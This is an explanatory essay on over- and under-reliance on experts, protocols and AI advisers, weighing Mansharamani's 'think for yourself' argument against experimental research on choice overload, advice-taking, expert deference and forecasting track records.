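# Over-reliance on experts, protocols and computer systems, and how to combine their advice with one's own judgement

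## The argument that people have outsourced their thinking

A decision aid is any source of advice about what to conclude or do, such as an expert, a written protocol, a formula or a computer system. Most people use several a day. Drivers follow the route on a phone, patients take the tablets their doctors prescribe, and nurses compare a temperature with the threshold in a guideline. Following such advice saves effort and usually leads to a good result. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice that they could have rejected, and under-reliance when a person rejects advice that is right.

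Vikram Mansharamani, a Harvard lecturer who advises company boards on uncertainty, thinks over-reliance has become widespread. In *Think for Yourself* (2020), a book for business readers, he argues that people surrounded by data have handed too much of their judgement to experts, protocols and technology. "Outsourcing decisions is not itself a problem," he writes in a passage that Worth magazine quoted, but he worries that people do it by default, without noticing.

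### From abundance to dependence

The argument is a chain of causes that starts with the growth of information and options. With so many options, people come to believe that a perfect one must exist. In the interview *'Keep Experts on Tap — Not on Top'*, Mansharamani gives the example of choosing a film for the evening. With millions of titles on demand, viewers expect one to fit their mood exactly, so almost any choice disappoints them.

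The same belief makes ordinary decisions feel risky, because people may have overlooked a better option. Mansharamani calls this the fear of missing out, and he thinks it drives people towards anyone or anything that promises to find them the best option. The chapter *Outsourced Thinking* sorts these sources of help into three kinds. Individual experts, such as doctors and lawyers, know a field. Technologies have built-in expertise, and their algorithms steer people less noticeably than a person would. Rules extend expertise through an organisation by governing what its members think and do.

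He argues that all three direct attention to a narrow part of the problem. In his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, he compares this to looking for lost keys in a dark car park. An expert shines a spotlight on one patch of ground and the owner searches only there, although nobody has established that the keys fell there. He told the interviewer in Mind Tools' *Think For Yourself* that focusing on some things means ignoring others, and that people who let an expert choose the focus lose track of what they are ignoring.

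He gave The Irish Times a hypothetical medical example. A cardiologist finds high cholesterol and prescribes a statin, a drug that lowers it. The cholesterol falls. A year later an endocrinologist finds that the statin has raised the patient's blood sugar, and the new risk cancels the benefit to the heart. The example shows how a side effect could undo a treatment's benefit, but data from real patients are needed to tell whether the harm from statins outweighs the benefit, and in how many patients.

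The last step in the argument is a loss of skill, because people who let others direct their attention get less practice at directing it themselves. In *Thinking For Yourself*, an essay for the Social Impact Review, Mansharamani describes self-reliance that atrophies until people follow expert guidance blindly. If he is right, the process reinforces itself, since people who have lost the habit of judging are also less able to judge the next piece of advice.

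### Experts "on tap, not on top"

Blind deference does not last, according to the same essay. Experts who do not understand people's circumstances eventually give them bad advice, and political and business leaders call for the experts' downfall. Opinion then overrides technical knowledge, results worsen again, and the public goes back to deferring. Mansharamani thinks dismissing experts completely is as harmful as deferring to them completely.

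He proposes a middle course, which is to keep experts "on tap, not on top". The expert's advice is then one input to a decision that the client controls. His proposal is based on the claim that experts know more about their field, but clients know more about their own aims and circumstances.

The claim is most convincing in Mansharamani's story about his accountant, from the Mind Tools interview. The accountant told him that accelerated depreciation, which moves tax deductions into the early years of an asset's life, always made sense. Mansharamani was thinking of selling the following year and asked the accountant to work out the alternative. The accountant said there wasn't time, and Mansharamani hired a new one. The first accountant could not have known from tax expertise alone that the client was considering a sale.

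Mansharamani also limits his argument by type of problem, using the Cynefin framework, which classifies the settings in which people make decisions. Rules and technology can handle simple problems, where cause and effect are obvious. Specialists do well on complicated ones, such as a car that has broken down, because there is a stable cause even if only a mechanic can find it. In complex settings, such as a financial bubble, the causes shift and interact, so he would consult several experts from different fields before trusting any one of them.

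His practical advice, which includes asking questions and imagining failure in advance, is meant to keep the client in charge. But *Great Minds Think* (2020), a review in TD Magazine, observes that readers have to find the balance for themselves. The complaint is fair, because the slogan gives the client the final decision without explaining when to overrule the advice.

### Which links evidence can test

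Mansharamani's *Think for Yourself* argues largely from cases. Shea (2020), reviewing it for the PM World Journal, lists examples from Mansharamani's own life, his dealings with others and recent news. In one, as Mansharamani retells it, staff at a Dallas hospital during the 2014 Ebola epidemic sent home a feverish man who had recently returned from West Africa, and he later died of the disease. Cases like this show that a failure can happen but not how often it does, because nobody writes up the patients whom the same routine served well.

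Another weakness of the personal stories is that nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Mansharamani's doctor could not diagnose him and proposed a specialist, but Mansharamani went instead to a doctor with a different approach. He reports that this worked, but the specialist might also have found the cause.

He also cites experiments. Actuarial Review's *Thinking About Thinking* recounts one in which doctors compared surgery with radiation for lung cancer. When told that 90% of surgical patients survive the first month, 84% of the doctors preferred surgery. When told that 10% die in the first month, which is the same fact, only 50% did. This is good evidence that whoever words a choice can influence it. It fits less well with an argument about laypeople depending on experts, because the people influenced were themselves doctors.

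Most steps in the argument are empirical claims. Researchers can vary the number of options people are given and count how often they seek advice. They can check whether specialists miss problems outside their field more often than generalists do. They can take an aid away from long-standing users and compare their performance with that of people who never had it. The claim that people defer more than they once did is harder to test, because it needs comparable measurements from different periods. No experiment can determine how much control over one's own decisions is worth when giving it up would bring better results.

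The charge that outsourcing has gone "too far" depends on both facts and values. To assess it, one needs to know at least how often people accept bad advice and how often they refuse good advice.

### Counting both mistakes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
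| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer and rejecting right advice gives the wrong one. A person who accepts all the advice gets 90 cases right. A more sceptical person rejects 5 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 10 of the 90 right ones. Although the sceptic catches half of the adviser's errors, they get only 85 cases right (80 by accepting advice and 5 by rejecting it), 5 fewer than the person who accepts everything.

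The sceptic has some ability to tell right advice from wrong. They rejected 50% of the wrong advice and only 11% of the right advice, so they were about four and a half times as likely to reject an answer when it was wrong. But this adviser gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so a person would gain from overruling it only if they rejected wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they rejected right advice. If the adviser were right in only 60 cases of 100, the sceptic's same two rejection rates would produce about 73 correct answers instead of 60. Whether overruling advice improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the adviser is right as well as on the person's own ability to spot wrong advice.

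An experiment with the same structure produced a larger loss. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were right about 64% of the time, about 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the advice. The participants were not car dealers, and professionals might have been better at judging when to overrule the system.

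A single figure from those results can also easily mislead, since critics of blind deference and critics of stubbornness could each quote one accurately. People accepted wrong advice in only about 15% of trials, and rejecting right advice was the more common mistake. But they accepted roughly 61% of the wrong advice they saw and rejected 28% of the right advice.

The overall acceptance rate is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who accepts two-thirds of its advice. The person is right every time if they reject only wrong advice, but only a third of the time if they reject only right advice.

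Final accuracy can also be a misleading measure of judgement, because people can raise it just by agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. Mishra and colleagues varied how much of the system's reasoning participants could see. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest, mostly because people agreed with the system more often. The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, a drop small enough to be chance.

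Counting only the errors people catch has the opposite defect, because anything that puts people off advice altogether will appear to succeed. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a milder form of this problem. They gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and on estimating the number of beans in a jar, and tried three ways of making them more careful with it. These measures reduced over-reliance, but generally by reducing all reliance, including the useful kind. Many researchers still measure only over-reliance or only under-reliance. Among 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

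The same review discusses a problem with the two-by-two table, which is that someone who already held a mistaken view and then received advice that agreed with it is classed as over-reliant, although the advice changed nothing. Most researchers now ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they can see who changed their mind and in which direction. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Both rates are low, and the higher one measures under-reliance, the opposite of the problem Mansharamani describes. But quiz teams are practised at the task, unlike most people who consult a doctor or a tax adviser.

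Finally, the worked example treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but in practice some do more harm than others. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers using a chatbot, notes that a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. A worker who rejects a correct answer relies instead on training, supervisors and colleagues, so the patient still gets the usual standard of care. In the example with 100 cases, the sceptic removed 5 errors and introduced 10, which is worthwhile if each error removed would have done more than twice as much harm as each error introduced.

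## Whether too much information makes people defer

The first link in Mansharamani's argument, that abundance leads people to defer, combines the claim that having many options can make choosing worse with the claim that overloaded people then turn to an adviser. Psychologists have studied the first claim, which they call choice overload, for more than 25 years, but they have much less evidence on the second.

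### When more options put people off

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from an upscale grocery store, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams from one brand. Every shopper who approached the table received a coupon for a dollar off any of that brand's jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of them used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment from the same 2000 paper, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 were less satisfied with their choice (5.5 on a 7-point scale, against 6.3).

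Others have struggled to reproduce these results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe several failed attempts, including a repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original number. They also pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average difference between small and large sets of options was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), with positive values meaning overload. Some experiments found strong overload, but others found that people did better with more options. Published articles were more likely than unpublished manuscripts to report overload.

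An average effect near zero can hide real effects that cancel out. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the task is difficult (because time is short, for example), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they mainly want to save effort. The overall effect was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for these four conditions.

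In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) explain how the two meta-analyses can both be right. Extra options improve the chance of a good match but take effort to compare, so satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so the result depends on where the peak lies. If a wine lover is happiest with 30 bottles to choose from and a novice with 8, the wine lover will probably prefer a shelf of 24 to a shelf of 6, while the novice may prefer the 6. Zhang and Xu argue that the pattern of conflicting results in this literature could arise only if there is such a peak and its position varies.

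Part of Mansharamani's account fits this research. He says film viewers are disappointed because a huge catalogue has raised their hopes. Kristin Diehl and Cait Poynor proposed the same mechanism, and in their experiments people who chose wallpapers and camcorders from larger ranges were less satisfied. The idea that people suffer because they are looking for a perfect option has less support. If it were right, people who habitually search for the best option should be the most prone to overload, but Scheibehenne and colleagues report that the studies testing this did not find it. They add that a better measure of the habit might change the result.

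None of this shows that people defer. The pooled experiments measured satisfaction, whether people chose anything, how much they consumed and how firmly they kept to their choice. Choosing nothing is different from asking for advice. People can also handle many options without help, by taking the first that is good enough or ruling out any that lack an essential feature.

### Handing over a difficult choice

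*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports the closest test of the missing step. In the experiment, 589 people in the UK chose among lotteries for real money. For some choices, they could pay 10p or £1, depending on their group, to have an earlier participant's decision applied to them instead. They picked that participant from a panel of five.

The tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, people chose between two lotteries that were identical except that heads and tails were swapped, so neither was better. The middle task offered six lotteries, two of them clearly inferior. In the hardest, people divided 100 units among six such lotteries.

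About half of the participants delegated even the easiest choice. Going from two lotteries to six raised the rate by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The hardest task, which was more complicated, raised it by a detectable 11 points over the easiest. A defender of Mansharamani could reply that the hardest task also had by far the most options, because there are a vast number of ways to divide 100 units. The experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the number of options.

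It does show that people delegate for reasons unrelated to abundance, since nobody needs help choosing between two equivalent coin tosses. Freer and colleagues put this down to blame shifting, a term they use broadly for any wish to avoid making the decision oneself. Saving effort seems to matter less. In a follow-up with 200 people, delegating saved no work because participants had to complete the task first. The delegation rate fell by only about 7 percentage points, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

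Having more options might instead change whom people defer to. In *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion*, Filiz (2024) expected that people choosing among several human experts and several algorithms that were more accurate than the experts would pick an algorithm, because they would want a choice they could easily justify. Having more alternatives had no effect on men and made women more inclined to avoid the algorithms.

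These experiments varied the number or complexity of options. Information overload is harder to study. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) looks at college applications using simulated applicants. Its authors explain that nobody can observe the same person with and without a news feed, and that most personal decisions can't be scored objectively afterwards. They use the simulations to explore possible mechanisms, not as a substitute for evidence from people.

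### Measuring how far advice moves people

Research on advice-taking approaches the problem from the other end. It starts with people who have already received advice and measures how much they use it. Participants usually answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

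weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, hears an adviser say 160 and settles on 118. They have moved 18 of the 60 beans towards the advice, so the weight they gave it is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and 0.5 means they split the difference. If the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the case. Averages can also mislead, because a group average of 0.3 might mean that everyone moved 30% of the way, or that three in ten adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it.

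Experiments usually find that people adjust their opinions too little after getting advice. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimates and revised their own. They gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, although weighting the two more equally would have made them more accurate. Later experiments have often found that people give advice an average weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, whereas the best weight is 0.5 when two people are equally accurate and make independent errors. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people favor their own opinions because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

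If people usually discount advice, it is doubtful that they defer too much in general, and urging them to rely more on themselves could make their decisions worse. Freer and colleagues also point to experiments in which people kept control of a decision even when handing it over would have been in their interest.

But the conflict is less direct than it looks, because the standard experiment makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which gives them a position to defend. Mansharamani worries about people who never form their own view, such as a driver who turns on the navigation before thinking about the route. An experiment that first asked the driver to choose a route would prevent the behaviour he describes.

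Many experiments also use advice from other participants, who know no more than the person they advise, whereas Mansharamani writes about doctors, lawyers and accountants, who usually know much more than their clients. A client who gives a specialist's estimate a weight of 0.6 defers more than the typical participant but may still give it too little weight.

### What makes people lean on advice

People discount advice less when the task is hard. In experiments published by Francesca Gino and Don Moore in 2007, people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. The best weight was the same for both, because the advice was also less accurate on hard tasks. People seem to have noticed that their own judgement was poor on these tasks without allowing for the adviser's difficulty with them. Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in other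 papers, which she denies, so independent evidence is important.

In a 2021 study, Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs, with advice attributed to either an algorithm or a crowd of other people. As the task became harder, participants relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd. They were also quicker to disregard bad advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, so difficulty did not make them accept the algorithm's suggestions uncritically.

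Time pressure also makes people defer slightly more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight given to AI advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Participants who were more confident in their unaided judgements relied slightly less on the AI, though this difference was of borderline significance. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but agreeing with it may have made them confident.

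Time pressure may also best explain any link between abundant information and deference, because people are overloaded only when they have more to consider than they have time for. Scheibehenne and colleagues include two chocolate experiments that differed in time pressure. Choosing from 30 chocolates instead of 6 had almost no effect on satisfaction when people could take their time (0.08 standard deviations), but a very large one when they felt rushed (1.21). Each figure comes from only 21 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but another researcher found a similar pattern. A shortage of time can therefore both make a large set of options unpleasant and push people towards advice.

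A higher fee for advice, by contrast, can make people defer less. When Freer and colleagues raised the fee from 10p to £1, delegation fell by 17 percentage points among people who could see how well the advisers had chosen but not how much they had earned. The higher fee made little difference when people could see the advisers' past earnings. Those earnings were mostly luck, but they ranged from £2.50 to £8.50, which may have made a £1 fee look small.

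*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which is about AI systems that sometimes withhold advice, cites research showing that people take less algorithmic advice when it takes more effort to process. This is a problem for the claim that overload leads to deference, because advice is itself more information. A patient already struggling with ten web pages may not read a specialist's long report, but they might still welcome a one-line instruction because it saves them from reading anything else.

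### Sensible deference and excessive deference

A person who asks for help with a hard problem may be acting sensibly. If a choice would take an evening of research and a knowledgeable friend can make it in a minute, deferring is worthwhile even if the result is slightly worse. Deference becomes excessive when people give up more in money, accuracy or control than they gain in better results and saved effort. A high rate of delegation does not show whether people are deferring too much.

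Freer and colleagues could make part of this comparison because they estimated how much money participants lost through their own poor choices, which is the most a perfect adviser could have saved them. In the groups with the 10p fee, the median loss was 25p in the middle task and 8p in the hardest, so the fee was potentially worth paying in the middle task but not quite in the hardest. Yet people delegated the hardest task more often than the middle one.

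The mismatch was much larger with the £1 fee. No participant lost more than 39p through poor choices in the hardest task, yet 60% of those who saw the advisers' quality ratings but not their earnings agreed to pay £1 to delegate it. They may have valued being spared the decision, but in financial terms they deferred too much. Because adding more lotteries had not increased delegation, this finding is also about complexity and the wish to avoid a decision.

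Little direct evidence shows that a growing supply of options and information has led people to defer more in everyday life. Large sets of options can make choosing worse under certain conditions, and people lean more on advice when a task is hard or rushed, but the link between abundance and deference is an inference from those two findings. To test it, researchers could randomly vary how much information people receive while keeping the time fixed, then offer them an adviser of known accuracy. The results would support the inference only if people given more information accepted more of the adviser's wrong answers, without saving enough effort or gaining enough correct answers to make up for them.

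## When it is reasonable to defer to an expert

People choosing among lotteries can at least understand the options, but a patient considering heart surgery often can't follow the reasons for it, let alone check them. Philosophers disagree about how far a person in that position should set aside their own judgement.

### Why trusting can be more rational than checking

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the classic case for deference. Hardwig starts with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He would be unable to understand some of the evidence however long he lived. For example, he believes relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the physics that supports it.

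Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe something without knowing the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. A patient may not know why a drug works, but know that the doctor has studied the question for years. If that were not enough, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

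He also makes the stronger claim that people who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would have worse beliefs, because their opinions on most subjects would be crude and untested. Asking other doctors about a cardiologist does not make a patient independent, because the patient is then relying on more experts. A layperson may raise an objection that is devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is. A patient may have to accept that an objection is wrong even though it still seems right to them.

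Experts also have to defer to others outside their own specialism. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

He allows exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided and nobody can say which of them are best, the layperson should suspend judgement where possible. These exceptions may cover a lot of ordinary advice, since many advisers earn more if the client says yes.

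### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski argues that when a layperson already has reasons of their own, an authority's belief should replace those reasons. She models this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which an order replaces a person's own reasons for acting. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to follow the ruling instead of their own views of the case. For this to be justified in matters of belief, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people must first judge conscientiously that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give them beliefs that survive their own reflection.

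One argument for letting an expert's judgement replace one's own is that people who weigh their own weaker reasons against the expert's will sometimes overrule the expert. They may then do worse than if they had accepted the advice, like the sceptic whose adviser was right 90% of the time.

Jennifer Lackey objects to replacing one's own reasons with an expert's word, because people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice that a trusted authority is leading them into something terrible. She prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) points out a different problem with replacement, that the person and the authority may already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. If a student proved a theorem and then learned that her professor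 also believed it, she would have to drop the proof and rely on the professor's word. Some defenders of replacement have narrowed the claim. For example, Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version that lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

The two views can lead to different decisions. Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a chest infection. The patient had a severe reaction to penicillin as a child, but her records don't mention it. If she treats the doctor's opinion as evidence, she has good reason to think the drug works against the infection but also to fear that it is dangerous for her, so she doesn't take it yet. Under Zagzebski's rule, read literally, she should disregard her memory of the reaction and take the tablet.

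Zagzebski could reply that the patient would not conscientiously trust a doctor who lacks such an important fact, so the doctor is not an authority on whether this patient can take the drug. That gives the right answer, but it requires the patient to use her own reasons to decide whether the doctor is an authority on the question, which is hard to distinguish from weighing those reasons against the doctor's opinion.

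In practice, the patient would tell the doctor about her childhood reaction to the drug. Suppose the doctor asks about it, arranges an allergy test and concludes that the drug is safe, as often happens with people who believe they are allergic to penicillin. The doctor's opinion now takes the reaction into account. If the patient still discounts that opinion because of the reaction, she counts the same evidence twice, so here it is better for her to replace her own reasons with the doctor's opinion.

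Much therefore depends on whether the expert's opinion already takes into account what the layperson knows. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) similarly concludes that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding the expert's opinion to their own reasons or replacing their reasons with it. Mansharamani's accountant, like the doctor before the conversation about the allergy, had not considered something his client knew, but he said there wasn't time to do so.

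### Choosing between two experts

None of this helps a patient whose two doctors disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig makes it look. He describes five sources of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts.

One way to choose between two experts is to compare their arguments. Novices can rarely judge the technical claims, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those too.

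When two experts disagree, novices can also find out how many other experts agree with each one, and how other experts rate the two. Goldman counts degrees and professional licences as such ratings, because they show that established members of the field were satisfied with the person's training.

Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly, but it is large enough to make a reader careful. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because the other experts a novice might ask have it too.

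The last source, which Goldman thinks may be the best, is the experts' track records. Novices can sometimes judge these without expert knowledge, because a claim that only an expert can make in advance may be one that anybody can check later. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible treatments or repairs to choose from. Experts with proven records can then vouch for others, including people they have trained.

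Experts' track records are often unavailable. Jurors, for example, can't look up an expert witness's past performance. Raw results can also be unfair to the best experts. A surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may lose more patients than a colleague who turns them away.

### When ten experts count as one

Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently, as Goldman shows with probability theory. The method is tempting because it requires no technical knowledge.

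Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally accurate expert who has examined separate evidence also endorses the claim, the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94%. Ten such endorsements would raise the odds to more than a million to one.

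Now suppose that nine of the ten repeated what the first one said. They would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement leaves the odds unchanged and the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman points out that agreement from people who copy only some of the time doesn't change the odds either, provided they are as likely to copy a false claim as a true one.

Followers who check a claim even slightly add a little evidence. If each of the nine would accept every true claim but independently catch 5% of false ones, the agreement of all ten raises the probability that the claim is true to about 86%. A second expert with separate evidence, in place of the nine, would raise it further. Two independent experts on the opposite side would outweigh ten who shared one source, by 16 to 4. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary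 scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

Agreement among experts can be evidence even when they have seen each other's work. An expert who looks hard for flaws in a colleague's argument, and would have rejected it on finding any, has added a real check. When two doctors at different hospitals follow the same guideline, their agreement adds little evidence that the guideline is right, although it makes it less likely that either misread it.

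### When experience produces skill

Novices can also ask whether experience in a field makes people good at the job. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were impressive. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback.

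Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about specific cases, and some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader is in a much worse position, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information about its future.

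A regular environment may still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over time. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself, and the new cases seemed to confirm his predictions.

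Many professionals are skilled at only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Clients can't judge where an expert's skill ends by how confident the expert is, because people often feel just as sure of intuitions that aren't based on skill. Clients can learn more by asking how often the expert has handled this exact kind of problem and how soon the expert found out whether they were right.

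The two conditions apply to intuition, which some experts depend on much less. An engineer who calculates the load on a new type of bridge may never have seen one fail, but the calculation uses physics that others have tested thoroughly.

### Political forecasts

Long-range political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of a field without reliable cues. Their evidence is Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock had noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026: *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

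He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a total of about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts separately the probabilities given to each question's three possible outcomes. A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

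Tetlock scored the answers in two ways, which Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. If governments win 70% of elections, someone who gives every government a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the winners from the losers.

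The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. More years of experience did not help, and the experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Thinking style mattered more. Experts who drew on many small ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than those who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs. Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, making 59% of the adjustment that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

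These results are a poor reason to trust one's own forecasts over an expert's. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, but Collins notes that the experts clearly outperformed the Berkeley undergraduates in the study, whose forecasts were dreadful. A specialist may forecast no better than a well-informed outsider but still much better than someone who has paid little attention to the subject.

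The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the test also put experts at a disadvantage. In a 2007 Econlib post summarizing his review essay on the book, he says the questions were too hard for experts because Tetlock left out those they would consider dumb, and too easy for random guessing because the fixed answers ruled out absurd guesses. In *Tackling Tetlock*, he concludes that the study shows overconfidence on controversial questions but is not evidence against findings on which experts agree. This limit is fair, since anyone who cites Tetlock to dismiss what economists agree on about trade is using evidence about a different kind of question.

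Forecasting has since become much easier to assess. The platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The top four individual forecasters in the 2026 round were still human. A team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the best ten, scoring 12 points below the professionals, so adding more systems did not make up for their lower quality.

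AI does as well or better in other comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

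For a question about the next few months, a forecaster with a scored record, human or AI, is therefore probably a better source than a famous specialist without one. The Metaculus questions were about events a few months away at most, so the results don't show that anyone can predict politics a decade ahead.

### "Do your own research"

The most serious objection to telling people to think for themselves is that they may end up further from the truth. In a 2005 paper, Michael Huemer compares three ways of handling a question that experts have studied: adopt their view, suspend judgement, or examine the arguments oneself. He argues that examining the arguments is usually the least reliable. If the experts agree and a layperson disagrees with them, the layperson is more likely to be wrong. If the experts are still divided after years of work, a layperson is unlikely to settle the question with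 a few evenings of reading.

Neil Levy argues that lay people who research expert topics tend to lose knowledge, though they can gain understanding. He suggests exploring a subject to understand the experts' view, without expecting to be able to test it. Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning add that beginners often lack the skill to evaluate what they find and don't realise it, so a little research can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

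In experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2024, people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, apparently because some searches led to unreliable sites. The articles covered recent news, however, and searching may work better on subjects where good sources are easier to find.

The objection is strongest in fields where experts have good track records. It is weaker against doubting experts' long-range political forecasts, but anyone who doubts those would be sensible to doubt their own forecasts too.

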